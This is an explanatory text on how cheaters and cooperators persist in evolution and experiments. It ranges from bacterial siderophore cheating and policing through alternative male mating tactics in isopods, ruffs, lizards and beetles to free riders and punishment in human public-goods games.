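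This prudence brings *c* in the table close to zero. It prevents cheaters from gaining but does not remove those already present, because they are no worse off than cooperators. Any small disadvantage to cheating would then eliminate them.

A third kind of constraint comes from the arrangement of genes. *P. aeruginosa* can stop making the iron-binding molecule pyoverdine but keep the receptor that absorbs it. This is harder for *Burkholderia cenocepacia*, which Sathe, Mathew and colleagues (2019) studied in *Genetic architecture constrains exploitation of siderophore cooperation in the bacterium Burkholderia cenocepacia*. The genes for making its main iron-binding molecule, ornibactin, and the gene for the ornibactin receptor lie in one operon, a stretch of DNA that the cell reads as a unit. Deleting one of the production genes also reduced the activity of the receptor gene.

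Sathe and colleagues grew a strain that made no iron-binding molecules alongside one that made only ornibactin, with the non-producer's starting share ranging from 1% to 99%. The non-producer lost at every ratio. When they gave it a separate, working copy of the receptor gene, it won. This is strong evidence that a shortage of receptors had kept the non-producer from cheating.

*B. cenocepacia* makes a second iron-binding molecule, pyochelin, whose receptor gene lies in a different operon. Non-producers outgrew a strain that made only pyochelin when they were common, but lost to it when they started below about 10% of the population, so cheaters of this kind might never become established. The non-producer also outcompeted the normal strain, which makes both molecules, so the linked ornibactin genes did not fully protect it.

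The link between the genes can also break. Several related species no longer have the whole arrangement, and one of them, *B. paludis*, takes up ornibactin without making any.

### Producers that adapt to cheaters

Cooperators may also evolve while cheaters are exploiting them. In *Adaptation to public goods cheats in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, O'Brien, Luján and colleagues (2017) let producers of iron-binding molecules evolve for about 190 generations. Six populations lived with 90% cheaters and six with none. Each population consisted of six tubes. After every round, the researchers pooled samples from a population's tubes, spread the mixture on plates with an antibiotic that killed the cheaters, and picked single producer colonies to start new tubes. They then added fresh cheaters of the original type, so only the producers could evolve.

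Producers from the six populations with cheaters made less pyoverdine, which left less for cheaters to exploit. In five of these populations, a new type appeared that made less pyoverdine but more pyocyanin, a toxin that also converts iron into a form cells can absorb without a special receptor. The new type replaced the original producers in three populations.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the evolved producers against their ancestor in the presence of cheaters. Producers that had lived with cheaters did better than those that had not, but they only about matched the ancestor, and without cheaters they did worse. The researchers did not measure whether the cheaters' share fell. Cheaters could still benefit from the switch, because added pyocyanin improved their growth more than it improved the producers'. The experiment therefore shows that producers can reduce their losses to cheaters,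 but not that they can drive cheaters out.

The new type had also lost *lasR*. On a diet of protein, it would probably be a cheater itself.

### Who pays for policing?

Policing can also be a public good, because when one cooperator poisons cheaters, its neighbours benefit whether or not they make poison themselves. Cooperators that make none can outgrow those that do, and policing may disappear even though it helps the group. Economists call this second-order free riding, and it also arises when people pay to punish others.

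The problem is smallest where enforcement does little harm to the enforcer or benefits it directly. A soybean plant that supplies less to an unproductive nodule probably saves resources for itself, so it benefits whatever other soybeans do. Built-in constraints avoid the problem because they need no enforcer.

Honeybee workers sometimes eat the queen's eggs by mistake while policing. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* tracked undisturbed eggs for two days and found that workers removed 9.6% of those in the cells for males and 4.1% of those in the cells for workers. Early experiments had suggested that about half of the queen's eggs died this way, but the researchers had moved the eggs with forceps, mostly into unrelated colonies. The queen soon replaced most of the eggs that workers removed, so the lasting loss was only about 1.5% in each type of cell. Workers that police also tend to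 help relatives, because they replace nephews with more closely related brothers.

The burden of making cyanide is as uncertain as cyanide's effect on cheaters. Wang and colleagues found that making it slowed growth, while Smith and colleagues found no measurable difference between strains that made cyanide and strains that did not. Yan and colleagues (2019) suggest that cooperators may delay most of the burden until cheaters are present. If so, a cooperator that stopped policing would gain very little while cheaters were rare.

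### Can enforcement last if it works?

Successful enforcement removes the cheaters that make it worthwhile. Suppose that enforcement lowers an individual's fitness by 0.1% but prevents a 10% loss whenever it meets a cheater. Enforcement then has a net benefit only if more than 1% of encounters are with cheaters. Below that level, individuals that do not enforce are fitter, so enforcement declines until cheaters increase again. The share of cheaters might settle at around 1% or rise and fall around that level, as in the game between dishonest sellers and buyers who check.

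New cheaters can also keep arriving by mutation or migration, which maintains some selection for enforcement. Enforcement can last without cheaters if it has another use. Cyanide, for instance, poisons many competing species. Smalley, An and colleagues (2015), in *Quorum Sensing Protects Pseudomonas Aeruginosa*, found that cyanide and other toxins helped *P. aeruginosa* compete with *Burkholderia multivorans* and stopped that species from exploiting *P. aeruginosa*'s protease. Schuster, Sexton and Hense (2017), in *Why Quorum Sensing Controls Private Goods*, argue that quorum sensing controls enzymes such as the one that breaks down adenosine because this control has other benefits, and that restraining cheaters is a by-product.

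The ant *Camponotus floridanus* may be another example. Its workers eat eggs laid by other workers, although workers very rarely lay any while a queen is present. Even after losing their queen, they took about 60 days to start laying. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* suggests that the ants may destroy any egg that smells unfamiliar. Selection could preserve that habit even if no worker in the colony ever cheats, because it helps ants tell their own brood from food.

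## Alternative mating tactics, inherited and conditional

In many animals, some males exploit the effort that rivals put into attracting females. A territorial male defends a nest, burrow or display site where females come to mate. A sneaker, usually a smaller male, slips in and mates before the owner can drive him off. A female mimic is a male that looks or behaves like a female, so the owner may leave him alone. Biologists call these behaviours alternative reproductive tactics.

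### Is a sneaker a cheater?

A sneaker benefits from a territory that he did nothing to defend, much as a yeast cheater benefits from its neighbours' sugar, but he is closer to a thief than to a cheater under West and colleagues' definition of cooperation. They define a cooperative behaviour as one that natural selection favours at least partly because it benefits others. A territorial male defends his site for his own benefit, and other males' use of it is an unwanted side effect.

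Sneakers and yeast cheaters also differ in their effect on the population. Every egg has only one father, so a sneaker gains what another male loses, and the total number of offspring may stay the same. Yeast cheaters can reduce the total because they leave less sugar for everyone. Sneakers can also reduce it in species whose territorial males guard the eggs, since unguarded eggs might die.

Despite these differences, sneakers and cheaters both raise the question of why two types coexist instead of one replacing the other. For sneakers, the answer depends on whether a male inherits his tactic or adopts it according to his condition.

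### Inherited types must do equally well

If sons inherit their fathers' tactic, whichever type leaves more offspring will spread. A stable mixture therefore requires the types to have equal average fitness, including their chances of surviving to breed. If the types survive equally well, each must father a share of the offspring equal to its share of the males. Suppose sneakers father 20% of the offspring however many of them there are. Their share of the males will then settle at 20%, because at 10% each sneaker fathers twice as many offspring as the average male and sneakers increase, while at 30% each fathers two-thirds as many as the average male and they decline.

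The best-known test of equal fitness involves *Paracerceis sculpta*, a small marine crustacean, or isopod, that breeds inside sponges in the Gulf of California. Its males belong to three inherited types, called alpha, beta and gamma. Shuster and Wade (1991), in *Equal mating success among male reproductive strategies in a marine isopod*, sampled the population every month for two years and found that the three types had equal average success. Shuster (2008), in *The expression of crustacean mating strategies*, gives the figures:

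| Type | Behaviour | Share of 555 males | Average mates | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | Large; guards females in a sponge | 81% | 1.52 | 1.36–1.68 |
| Beta | Looks and behaves like a female | 4% | 1.25 | 0.39–2.11 |
| Gamma | Tiny; slips past the alpha | 15% | 1.37 | 0.92–1.82 |

The data are consistent with alpha and beta males having equal success, but the sample included only 20 betas, so their true average could be from about a quarter of the alphas' average to well above it.

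Shuster argues that sneakers often seem unsuccessful because biologists overlook the territorial males who fail to mate. Alphas with at least one mate averaged 2.22 mates, which implies that about a third of alphas had none. Leaving out the alphas without mates would make betas appear only 56% as successful as alphas.

The same reasoning shows how easily sneakers can invade. Suppose there are equal numbers of males and females, and each successful territorial male has three mates. Only a third of territorial males can be successful, and the average across all of them is one mate. A rare sneaker who can always find a group of females does better than this average if he gets more than a third of the matings in one group. If successful males have ten mates each, the threshold falls to a tenth. Shuster's *Alternative Reproductive Behaviors* reports that alpha male isopods had between 0 and 11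 females. *Female copying and sexual selection in a marine isopod crustacean, Paracerceis sculpta* (1991) suggests that females' habit of gathering in large groups helps beta and gamma males persist.

Gross (1996) reviewed the evidence in *Alternative reproductive strategies and tactics* and was not convinced that the three types were equally fit. The calculations left out differences in how quickly males matured and how many died while dispersing. If gammas were 20% more likely than alphas to survive to breed, for example, and had equal mating success, they would be 20% fitter. No one had measured paternity for every combination of males or tested whether each type did better when rare.

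In *Bateman Gradients and Alternative Mating Strategies in a Marine Isopod*, Saunders and Shuster (2019) let 41 males mate with one to five females each and found no significant difference between the male types in the number of offspring per mating. Counting mates therefore seems a reasonable way to compare adult males' reproductive success, but the questions about survival and rarity remain open.

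### Three kinds of ruff

Male ruffs, which are wading birds, gather on display grounds called leks, where males known as independents defend small territories. Satellites have no territory but display alongside independents, which may attract more females. Faeders are small, look like females and steal matings. Satellites therefore partly cooperate, while faeders only exploit. *Large-scale sampling of potential breeding sites in male ruffs*, which tracked males by satellite, notes that faeders depend on territory owners being present.

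Independents make up 80–95% of male ruffs, according to *A comparison of the association between large haplotype blocks under selection*. Satellites make up about 10–20% and faeders 1–2%, according to *Distinct space-use patterns are associated with alternative reproductive tactics in lekking ruffs*.

In 2016, Clemens Küpper and colleagues traced the three types to an inversion, a stretch of chromosome that has flipped end to end, as did Sangeet Lamichhaney and colleagues in a separate study. The inversion contains up to 125 genes, according to *Gene Expression Modification by an Autosomal Inversion*. It rarely exchanges pieces with the normal version, so birds inherit its genes as a block. Faeders carry one version of the inversion and satellites carry another. In 2025, Jasmine Loveland and colleagues linked the low testosterone of both types to a single gene in the inversion, *HSD17B2*,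 whose enzyme converts testosterone into a weaker hormone.

*How inversion variants can shape neural circuitry* dates the faeder version to about 3.8 million years ago and the satellite version to about 500,000 years ago. A rare type would be unlikely to survive that long by chance, so selection has probably preserved both versions.

Part of the explanation is that an embryo with two inverted copies dies. Every living satellite or faeder has one inverted and one normal copy, so when two such birds mate, a quarter of their embryos die. These losses increase as carriers become more common, so the inversion cannot take over. If carriers of both sexes otherwise produced 10% more young than non-carriers and birds mated at random, carriers would settle at about 15% of the population. The two groups would still leave different numbers of surviving young, because about half of the carriers' young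 would not have the inversion. The rule that inherited types must be equally fit is exact only when offspring are always the same type as their parents.

Females can also carry the inversion, which may harm them even if it helps their sons. Giraldo-Deck, Loveland and colleagues (2022), in *Intralocus conflicts associated with a supergene*, followed 186 captive females for three years. In the time that independent females took to lay 100 eggs, they would raise about 25 young to fledging. The estimate was 16 for satellite females and only 3 for faeder females, who laid fewer and smaller eggs and lost more embryos. The researchers then calculated how successful males would have to be to keep the three types at their current shares:

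| | Independents | Satellites | Faeders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of males (approximate) | 81% | 18% | 0.8% |
| Share of eggs they must fertilize | 76% | 22% | 2.4% |
| Success per male (average = 1) | 0.94 | 1.20 | 2.94 |

For the faeder type to persist, faeder males would need nearly three times the average male's reproductive success, or only about 1.2 times if faeder females did as well as other females. These figures assume that the shares are stable and that the types survive equally well. Nobody has yet measured whether wild faeders fertilize that many eggs. Under these assumptions, a mating tactic can greatly increase males' reproductive success and still remain very rare.

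### A cycle of three lizards

Inherited types can also persist without settling at a stable ratio. Male side-blotched lizards have orange, blue or yellow throats. As *No evidence for differential sociosexual behavior and space use* explains, orange males take large territories from blue males but cannot guard all the females in them. Yellow males look like females and sneak matings in these territories. They have less success against blue males, which guard their females closely. Each type therefore beats one rival and loses to the other, as in rock-paper-scissors.

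To see why this produces a cycle, we can give each type a payoff of 1 against itself, 2 against the rival it beats and 0 against the rival that beats it. If 60% of males are blue, 30% orange and 10% yellow, the average payoffs are 1.5 for orange, 0.8 for blue and 0.7 for yellow, so orange males increase. Once orange males are common, yellow males do best, and once yellow males are common, blue males do best.

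In 1996, Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported that a Californian population had followed this pattern over six years. The most common type changed from blue to orange to yellow and back to blue. *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* re-examined the pattern with records from 1990 to 2013 and data from experimental populations. Its estimates used a broader measure of fitness than the number of offspring males fathered and confirmed that each type beats one rival and loses to the other.

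The three types rarely do equally well in any one season, but over a complete cycle none gains overall, so their average growth rates are equal. Data from a single year are therefore a poor guide to the long-term share of yellow males or to the relative success of the three types.

Whether the cycle lasts depends on the payoffs. With the numbers above, the shares would cycle indefinitely under replicator dynamics. If the winner of each pairing got 3 instead of 2, the cycles would shrink until each type made up a third of males. If the winner got 1.5, the cycles would grow until one type became rare enough to disappear by chance.

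In other species with several colour types, the types do not necessarily use different mating tactics. *No evidence for differential sociosexual behavior and space use* looked for such differences in the common wall lizard and found none.

### Conditional tactics and the threshold model

Many males follow a rule such as "fight if large, sneak if small" rather than inheriting a fixed tactic. All males can have the same rule and still behave differently because some grew up with more food. Gross found hundreds of apparent examples of conditional tactics but only a few good candidates for inherited types.

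Horned dung beetles of the genus *Onthophagus* are a well-known case. Males that grow large as larvae develop long horns, which they use to fight for females. Smaller males develop tiny horns or none, and sneak matings instead. Researchers can change which kind of male develops by changing how much a larva eats.

In the threshold model, the success of each tactic depends on a male's condition, and he should switch at the point where the two do equally well. Suppose a beetle fathers 2 offspring if he sneaks, whatever his size, and 2(*L* − 4) if he fights, where *L* is his body length in millimetres. The best threshold is then 5 mm, where both tactics yield 2 offspring. The table shows three sizes of beetle, each a third of males.

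| Body length | Offspring if he sneaks | Offspring if he fights | Better tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 mm | 2 | 1 | Sneak |
| 5.5 mm | 2 | 3 | Fight |
| 6.5 mm | 2 | 5 | Fight |

Sneakers average 2 offspring and fighters average 4, but a sneaker would father only 1 if he fought. Males that follow the rule average 3.33 offspring, compared with 3 for males that always fight and 2 for males that always sneak, so neither inflexible type could invade, even though fighters do twice as well as sneakers.

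The share of sneakers then depends on how well larvae eat. If food were plentiful and every male exceeded 5 mm, none would sneak. If a food shortage left two-thirds of the next generation's males at 4.5 mm, two-thirds would sneak, without any genetic change.

The threshold can also change with a male's surroundings. Gross points out that a 10 cm male might sneak among 15 cm males but fight among 5 cm males. Male guppies sneak more and court less when they see a model predator, probably because courting makes them conspicuous. Sneaking may also become less rewarding as more males do it. In the beetle example, if sneakers' success fell from 2 offspring to 1, the best threshold would fall from 5 mm to 4.5 mm, and fewer males would sneak. Frequency dependence can therefore influence conditional tactics too, but these tactics can coexist without it.

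### Can unequal tactics last?

Shuster objects that, under this model, selection should remove sneakers if they leave fewer offspring, and cannot shape the rule if all males have identical genes for it. He is right that the rule could not evolve without genetic differences. But selection acts on inherited rules, not on the tactics that one rule produces. In the beetle example, a male with an inherited threshold of 6 mm would sneak at 5.5 mm and leave one fewer offspring as a result. Selection would favour a threshold of 5 mm, but small males would still sneak and leave fewer offspring than large ones.

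Joseph Tomkins and Wade Hazel made a similar case in 2007 for models in which males inherit different thresholds. Douglas Emlen had already shown in 1996 that beetle thresholds can evolve. Within seven generations, selective breeding changed the body size at which males of one *Onthophagus* species grew horns.

Gross warns that a resemblance between fathers and sons does not show that there are separate inherited types. If large fathers tend to have large sons, and large males grow horns, then horned fathers will tend to have horned sons even when every male has the same size threshold for growing horns.

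Sneakers need not be the less successful males either. Some male coho salmon return from the sea early as small "jacks" and sneak, while others return older and larger as "hooknoses" and fight. Gross notes that jacks come from the faster-growing young, which are probably in the best condition. If the tactic is conditional, maturing early must benefit those males, so jacks may have higher average fitness than hooknoses. Alternatively, frequency dependence may keep the two equally fit. Few studies have measured lifetime success well enough to decide, partly because counting matings is not enough. Jacks avoid some of the risk of dying at sea, so they could do well overall with fewer matings. In the related Atlantic salmon, researchers have found inherited differences in the body size at which young males mature early, which is consistent with a threshold that can evolve.

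Weapons can also reduce the number of offspring a male fathers per mating. In *Costs of weaponry*, female mites paired with unarmed males, called scramblers, had more offspring from the first mating than females paired with armed fighters. The males did not have to compete for the females, so the result does not show that fighters do worse overall.

Bluegill sunfish are another disputed case. Parental males build nests and guard the eggs. Other males, called cuckolders, mature several years earlier and do not become parental males later. They sneak into nests when small and mimic females when larger. In 1980, Gross and Eric Charnov estimated that about a fifth of males in a Canadian lake became cuckolders. They calculated that the two life histories would be equally successful if cuckolders also fertilized about a fifth of the eggs, and later paternity tests found a share close to that.

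That match supports equal fitness but does not show that males inherit their tactic. A young bluegill might become a cuckolder because of how fast he grows, and frequency dependence could still keep the average success of the two tactics similar. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to rear brothers under different conditions and see whether they followed the same life history.

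### Wasps that dig or enter

In a mixed strategy, each individual uses both tactics with fixed probabilities, and the two tactics must do equally well. Jane Brockmann, Alan Grafen and Richard Dawkins tested this idea in 1979 with the great golden digger wasp. A female usually digs a burrow, stocks it with paralysed insects and lays an egg there. Sometimes she enters an existing burrow instead, which saves the work of digging. The burrow may be abandoned, but if another female is still using it, both may stock it and then fight when they meet, and only one will lay an egg.

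Entering an existing burrow should be less successful for a female wasp as it becomes more common, because there are fewer newly dug burrows to enter and a greater chance of meeting another female. A first model, in which wasps chose between founding a burrow alone and joining another female, failed. The wasps did not seem to distinguish occupied burrows from abandoned ones, so they could not choose to join. A second model, in which they chose between digging and entering, fitted a population in New Hampshire but not one in Michigan. In New Hampshire, the same females used both tactics and laid roughly one egg per 100 hours with either.

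The New Hampshire result fits a mixed strategy, but it comes from only one population. The Michigan wasps may not have been at equilibrium, or the model may have left out something important there. In 1996 Gross concluded that nobody had documented a mixed reproductive strategy within either sex. Proving one would require showing that individuals have the same genes for the choice, that they choose at random and that each tactic does better when it is rare.

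### Birds that find food or join finders

Many birds that feed in flocks either search for food themselves (producers) or watch for others to find it and then join them (scroungers). Scrounging resembles sneaking because producers do not search in order to feed scroungers, but unlike sneaking, it can reduce how much the whole group gets.

Suppose six birds feed together, and each producer keeps finding patches of 12 seeds. It eats *a* seeds before the scroungers arrive and then shares the rest equally with all of them. With *S* scroungers, the average intakes for each round of searching are

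producer = *a* + (12 − *a*)/(*S* + 1)

scrounger = (6 − *S*)(12 − *a*)/(*S* + 1).

If *a* = 4, producers and scroungers do equally well when there are three of each, and every bird gets 6 seeds. Scroungers get more than producers when there are two scroungers, and less when there are four. Birds that switch to whichever tactic is doing better will therefore settle at three of each. If all six searched, each would get 12 seeds.

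The number of scroungers falls as the finder gets more seeds first, from four when it gets 2 seeds to three when it gets 4 and two when it gets 6. Like privatization in yeast, keeping part of the food makes producing worthwhile even when others exploit the producer.

In 2000, Kieron Mottley and Luc-Alain Giraldeau tested this kind of model with small captive flocks of nutmeg mannikins, a species of finch. Birds on one side of a cage could release seed, while those on the other side, the scroungers, could only eat what others released. The researchers first measured how well each tactic did with different numbers of scroungers and used the results to predict the share of scroungers at which the flock should settle. When they then let the birds move freely between the sides, the share of scroungers moved towards the predicted value. It changed when the researchers made scrounging more or less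 rewarding.

The mannikins adjusted within days, so their shares did not depend on differences in reproduction. Equal payoffs can therefore result from learning as well as from natural selection. The same individuals changed how often they scrounged when the payoffs changed, so they were not following a fixed inherited probability.

### Telling the explanations apart

Counting sneakers or scroungers cannot show why they persist. Researchers can learn more by changing the animals' condition, breeding them or altering the mixture.

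| Test | Inherited types | Conditional tactic | Mixed strategy with fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear brothers on rich and poor diets | Diet does not change a male's type | More brothers switch tactic on one diet | Both groups use the tactics equally often |
| Compare average success at equilibrium | Equal if types breed true | Can be unequal | Equal |
| Compare males just above and below the size threshold | No such threshold | The two tactics do about equally well | No such threshold |
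| Breed only from males that do not sneak | Sneakers become rarer in the next generation | Little change if males grow up in the same conditions | Little change |

The breeding test needs careful interpretation because dung beetles can inherit differences in size. Breeding only from large beetles could reduce sneaking in the next generation simply by producing larger sons. The diet test is more direct because it compares brothers, who have similar genes.

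None of these tests shows that each tactic does better when rare. To show that, researchers would have to set up groups with different shares of sneakers and measure how many offspring each male fathers. Gross knew of only two field studies of frequency dependence in mating tactics, one of them on bluegills.

A species can also combine inherited types with conditional tactics. *Distinct space-use patterns are associated with alternative reproductive tactics in lekking ruffs* describes young or weak independents that fail to win a territory and wander between mating opportunities. They can become territorial later, whereas a faeder is a faeder for life. Classifying ruffs only by whether they hold a territory would group these independents with faeders, even though selection on the inversion affects the numbers of each differently.

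## Free riders and conditional cooperators in human public-goods games

Economists study cheating in humans by paying volunteers to play games with known costs and benefits. In a typical public-goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens, which they can exchange for money at the end. Each player decides privately how many tokens to keep and how many to contribute to a shared project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, whether or not they contributed. A player who contributes *g* tokens when the whole group contributes *G* therefore earns

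20 − *g* + 0.4*G*.

A contributed token is worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the person who contributes it, so the contributor loses 0.6.

| The other three players | Earnings from contributing 20 | Earnings from contributing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Each contribute 20 | 32 | 44 |
| Each contribute 0 | 8 | 20 |

In both rows, a player earns 12 more tokens by contributing nothing. But if all four players contribute nothing, each earns 20 tokens, compared with 32 if they all contribute fully. *Why humans might help strangers* (Raihani and Bshary, 2015) describes the game as a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players. If people play it only once, contributing nothing is the evolutionarily stable strategy.

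Many people contribute anyway. Researchers sort most players into free riders, who contribute little or nothing whatever the others do, and conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others contribute more.

### Measuring the types

One contribution isn't enough to identify a player's type. Someone who contributes nothing could be a free rider, or a conditional cooperator who expects the others to contribute nothing. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, avoided this problem with the strategy method, in which players state in advance how they would respond to each possible situation.

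The 44 students each made an ordinary contribution. They then filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three players, from 0 to 20. A die roll selected the group member whose table would count, and the other three players' ordinary contributions determined which entry applied. Any entry could therefore affect a player's earnings. The students played only once, so they could not gain by building a reputation.

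Half of the students (22) were conditional cooperators, and 30% (13) were free riders, who entered zero in all 21 rows. Another 14% (6) contributed more as others' contributions rose to about 10 tokens, then less as they rose further. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns. The paper's abstract gives the share of free riders as a third, rounding up, but the difference doesn't matter in a sample this small, where the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 44%.

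Only four of the conditional cooperators matched the others exactly. Most contributed somewhat less, and 12% of the entries in their tables were above the others' average. Many conditional cooperators would be mild cheaters if cheating means contributing less than one's partners while benefiting from their contributions.

In *Experiments investigating cooperative types in humans*, Kurzban and Houser (2005) observed how people responded to one another during play. The details here come from *Conditional Cooperation and Group Dynamics* (Houser and Kurzban, 2003), an earlier working paper that appears to describe the same experiment. Students played in groups of four. Each student received 50 tokens, and every contributed token paid 0.5 to each player. After everyone made a first contribution, players took turns to see what the others were contributing and change their own amount. The game ended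 at a random point, and only the final contributions counted. Each student played at least seven games, with new partners each time.

The researchers fitted a straight line to each student's responses. They called students free riders if the line stayed below 25 tokens and cooperators if it never fell below 25. Students whose line sloped upwards and crossed 25 were conditional cooperators, which the 2005 paper calls reciprocators. Of the 84 students, 53 (63%) were conditional cooperators, 17 (20%) were free riders and 11 (13%) were cooperators. The other three matched none of these types.

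The two methods define free riding differently. A student who always contributed 10 of 50 tokens would be a free rider in the sequential game, but not under the contribution-table method, which applied that label only to students who entered zero throughout the table. The sequential game also gave selfish players a reason to contribute, because their partners could see the contribution and might give more in response. Some players classified as reciprocators in that game may have been trying to influence others rather than to treat them fairly.

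Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined 17 replications of the contribution-table experiment, with more than 7,000 observations. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, but very few people contributed a substantial amount regardless of what others did. The classification rule may therefore largely explain why 13% of students in the sequential game were classed as cooperators. These cooperators also tended to contribute more when others did, although their contributions were high throughout.

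Other samples give similar results. In the control group of a brain-stimulation experiment, *The Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* found 54% conditional cooperators and 21% free riders. FORRT's record of replications, *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, lists a 2009 study in Russia that found a share of conditional cooperators similar to the original study's, but a different mix of other types. In every sample for which these sources give percentages, free riders made up between a fifth and a third of players.

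### Do the players understand the game?

Players who appear to be conditional cooperators might be confused. A player who doesn't realise that contributing nothing earns the most might copy the others because they seem to know what to do. That player's contributions would then rise and fall with the group's, even if the player cared only about their own earnings.

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) tested this possibility in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* by having people play with computers. Computers gain nothing from contributions, so the players had no reason to treat them fairly. The players still divided into the same types as when they played with humans. People who misunderstood how to maximize their income also tended to contribute more. Standard control questions, which Fischbacher and his colleagues had relied on, did not guarantee that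 players understood the game.

The experiment does not prove that conditional cooperators are indifferent to fairness, because people might treat computers like humans out of habit. But habit alone would not explain why people who misunderstood the game contributed more.

In 2024, G. Wang and four colleagues argued that confusion could not explain cooperation. They made participants pass a quiz before playing and then asked how much a player should contribute to maximize their own benefit if the others had contributed 30. Only 2.5% of participants in one experiment and 4% in the other misunderstood the game by this measure.

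Strømland, Koppel and colleagues replied in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (2024) that 74% of participants in the second experiment had failed a different question, which asked whether the contribution that maximizes a player's earnings depends on what the others contribute. It does not, but someone who knows to contribute nothing when the others' total is fixed may still believe that contributing would persuade the others to give more in the same round. Strømland and colleagues also cite a study of 2,042 people in which about 40% failed a comprehension question and confusion substantially changed the distribution of types.

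Asking people whether they understood the game is a weaker test, because people who misunderstand it may still be confident that they understand it. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8% of participants reported that they had not fully understood the task, and excluding them did not change the results.

Confusion about the game could greatly change the estimated share of selfish players. If half of Fischbacher and colleagues' 22 conditional cooperators were selfish but confused, a majority of the students (24 of 44) would have been selfish. The number of confused students is unknown. The measured 30% is better evidence of how many people free rode in that game than of how many would if everyone understood it.

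### Why contributions decline

When people play repeatedly, contributions usually start fairly high and then fall. Conditional cooperation can explain this decline even if nobody changes type. Suppose a group contains one free rider, who never contributes, and three conditional cooperators, who each contribute 12 tokens in the first round. In every later round, each conditional cooperator contributes the average of what the other three players gave in the previous round. The free rider's zero lowers that average, so each conditional cooperator's contribution falls from 12 tokens to 8, then to 5.3, 3.6 and 2.4. By the fifth round, an observer might mistake the three conditional cooperators for free riders.

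Contributions can also decline without a free rider. If four conditional cooperators each contribute 90% of the others' previous average, their contributions fall from 12 tokens in the first round to 7.9 in the fifth. Fischbacher and his colleagues attributed the usual decline to both free riders and this incomplete matching, because the conditional cooperators in their study tended to contribute less than their partners.

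The mix of player types in a group affected its contributions in Houser and Kurzban's experiment. Average contributions fell from 60% of the players' tokens to about 35% during a game, but one group contributed everything from the fifth round onward, while another fell to zero. The researchers gave each group one point for every conditional cooperator and two for every cooperator. Each extra point was associated with about 21 more tokens in the final total, out of a possible 200. This relationship was similar in later games that the researchers had not used to classify the players.

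Players may also learn from their earnings that contributing loses them money. Most experiments show players what they earned and what others contributed, so a decline in contributions could reflect either learning or disappointment with other players. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) separated the two kinds of information in an experiment with 616 people in Switzerland and concluded that learning mattered more.

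Learning probably does not fully explain why contributions fall. In 1988, James Andreoni unexpectedly restarted a game after its final round, and contributions rose again. Players who had learned that contributing lost them money would have had little reason to resume. They may instead have been responding to what they expected others to contribute. In the brain-stimulation control group, players' estimates of others' contributions fell from 6.18 to 3.11 over ten rounds, while their own contributions fell from 4.93 to 3.14. Both explanations are consistent with this pattern, so it does not distinguish between them.

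### What punishment changes

Contributions need not collapse if players can punish free riders. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) found that people punished free riders heavily even when doing so cost them money and brought them no material benefit. The further a player's contribution fell below the group's standard, the more severely the others punished that player.

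In a larger experiment in 2002, Fehr and Gächter had 240 students play in groups that changed after every round, so no two players met twice. After seeing one another's contributions, players could pay 1 token to take 3 from another player. Punishers could not benefit if the person they punished later contributed more, because they would never share a group again. Even so, more than four-fifths of the students punished someone at least once. Contributions rose over the rounds when punishment was possible and fell when it was not.

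Suppose three players contribute all 20 tokens and the fourth contributes nothing. The free rider earns 44 tokens and the others earn 24 each. If each contributor pays 2 tokens to punish the free rider, the free rider loses 18 and ends with 26, while the punishers end with 22. The free rider still earns more than the punishers but would have earned 32 by contributing. Punishment can therefore deter free riding even if free riders still earn the most.

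Each punisher gives up 2 tokens to deter behaviour that may next harm someone else, so human punishment allows the same second-order free riding as policing in other species. Albrecht, Kube and Traxler (2018), in *Cooperation and Norm Enforcement*, measured how 628 people contributed and punished. People's punishment usually matched their contributions, but a sizable share of free riders punished others for contributing too little, and some conditional cooperators did not punish at all.

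Some players punish people who contribute generously. In 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter compared students in 16 cities and found that this antisocial punishment was rare in cities such as Boston and Copenhagen but common in others, such as Athens and Muscat. Where it was common, allowing punishment raised contributions much less. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from about 6 of 20 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston.

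Players might punish generous players in revenge for earlier punishment. They could also do it to get ahead of others, as the title of *Punishment as a Means of Competition* suggests. Paying 1 token to take 3 from a rival improves the punisher's position relative to that rival by 2 tokens, whether the rival is a free rider or a cooperator.

Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017), in *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, found that a simple message appealing to players' goodwill could produce high contributions over many rounds, even without punishment. Free riders may contribute in response to such a message or to the threat of punishment, so high contributions under these conditions do not show that free riders are rare.

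### Does a steady share show an evolved equilibrium?

Kurzban and Houser concluded that their student participants belonged to a population in a stable polymorphic equilibrium, where different types persist because they do equally well. They pointed out that each participant's type was stable across games and that the types' earnings were "statistically identical".

The earnings in the 2003 paper were similar but not equal:

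| Type | Average final contribution | Average earnings per game | Total contributed by the three partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free riders | 7.3 | 76.5 | 60 |
| Conditional cooperators | 24.5 | 71.7 | 68 |
| Cooperators | 36.7 | 70.4 | 78 |

The last column follows from the payoff formula. If all three types had played with equally generous partners, free riders would have earned almost 15 tokens more than cooperators. They actually earned only 6 more because the cooperators' partners contributed more, probably in response to the cooperators' own contributions.

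The remaining difference in earnings may still be real. If every game were an independent observation, the gap between free riders and conditional cooperators would be about 2.5 times its standard error, which researchers would usually call significant. The true uncertainty is larger because the same students played several games and shared groups with one another. But with so few free riders and cooperators, the lack of a clear difference is weak evidence that the types earn the same.

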